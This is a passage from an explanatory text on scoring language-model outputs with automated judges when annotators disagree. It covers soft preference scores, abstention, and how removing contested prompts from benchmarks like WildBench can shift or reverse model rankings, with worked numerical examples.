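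For many uses, an estimate of how people's preferences split is a better output than a verdict or an abstention. If a judge estimates that 60% of people prefer A, a leaderboard can give A 0.6 of a win and B 0.4, and a reward model can train on 0.6 instead of 1. Abstaining would discard this information, and escalating would take extra work to reach a verdict that 40% of people reject. If the system accepts only "A", "B" or "tie", a tie is a reasonable answer near an even split, though it hides whether people are indifferent or firmly divided. If a product must show everyone the same response, the majority's choice is still the better one, even at 60 to 40.

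A judge can report a split among annotators only if it can estimate one, and the available estimates are rough. A developer could therefore first take a sample of the doubtful pairs and collect a few labels on each. If the labels mostly agree, the uncertainty came from the judge's limitations, and more labels or a stronger judge will help. If the annotators disagree, the developer can record the split and stop there.

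### Removing contested pairs from a benchmark

Another response to disagreement is to leave contested cases out of an evaluation. Zhang and colleagues propose this for WildBench, using their trained reward model to find the most divisive prompts. They have good reason to, because WildBench's judge always favoured the same type of response when one model complied with a request and another refused.

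In an invented example of the effect on a score, two models answer 1,000 prompts. On 21 of them, the first model complies and the second refuses, and 60% of people prefer compliance each time. The models are equally good on the other 979. If each pair were scored by the share of people who prefer each response, the first model would win 50.2% of the time. A judge that always prefers compliance gives it 51.1%. Removing the 21 prompts gives it 50.0%, which is closer to 50.2% than the judge's figure is.

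For an overall score, removing these prompts can therefore be better than using a one-sided judge. But the benchmark then no longer measures how models handle requests that some people think they should refuse, so a developer could change that behaviour completely without affecting the score. The remaining prompts are also not a random sample. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the most common causes of divided votes were length and format, so filtering removes many of the cases where length and format matter to people.

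When contested pairs are common, removing them can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of pairs are clear and 40% are contested, roughly as in MultiPref. Model X beats model Y on 52% of the clear pairs, but on the contested pairs an average of 42% of people prefer X. X leads with 52% after filtering. Over all pairs, people prefer X only 0.6 × 52% + 0.4 × 42% = 48% of the time, so Y should lead.

Abstention has the same effect if a developer calculates win rates only from accepted verdicts. A guarantee of 90% agreement applies only to those verdicts and does not show which model people prefer on the remaining pairs. Publishing the coverage next to the win rate would at least reveal the problem, and having people judge a small random sample of the abstained pairs could largely correct it. If people judged 100 of the contested pairs in this example, with one vote each, that sample would contribute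 a standard error of about two points to the estimate for X over all pairs. That is precise enough to show that X's four-point lead on the clear pairs may not hold overall, but not to say with confidence that Y is ahead.
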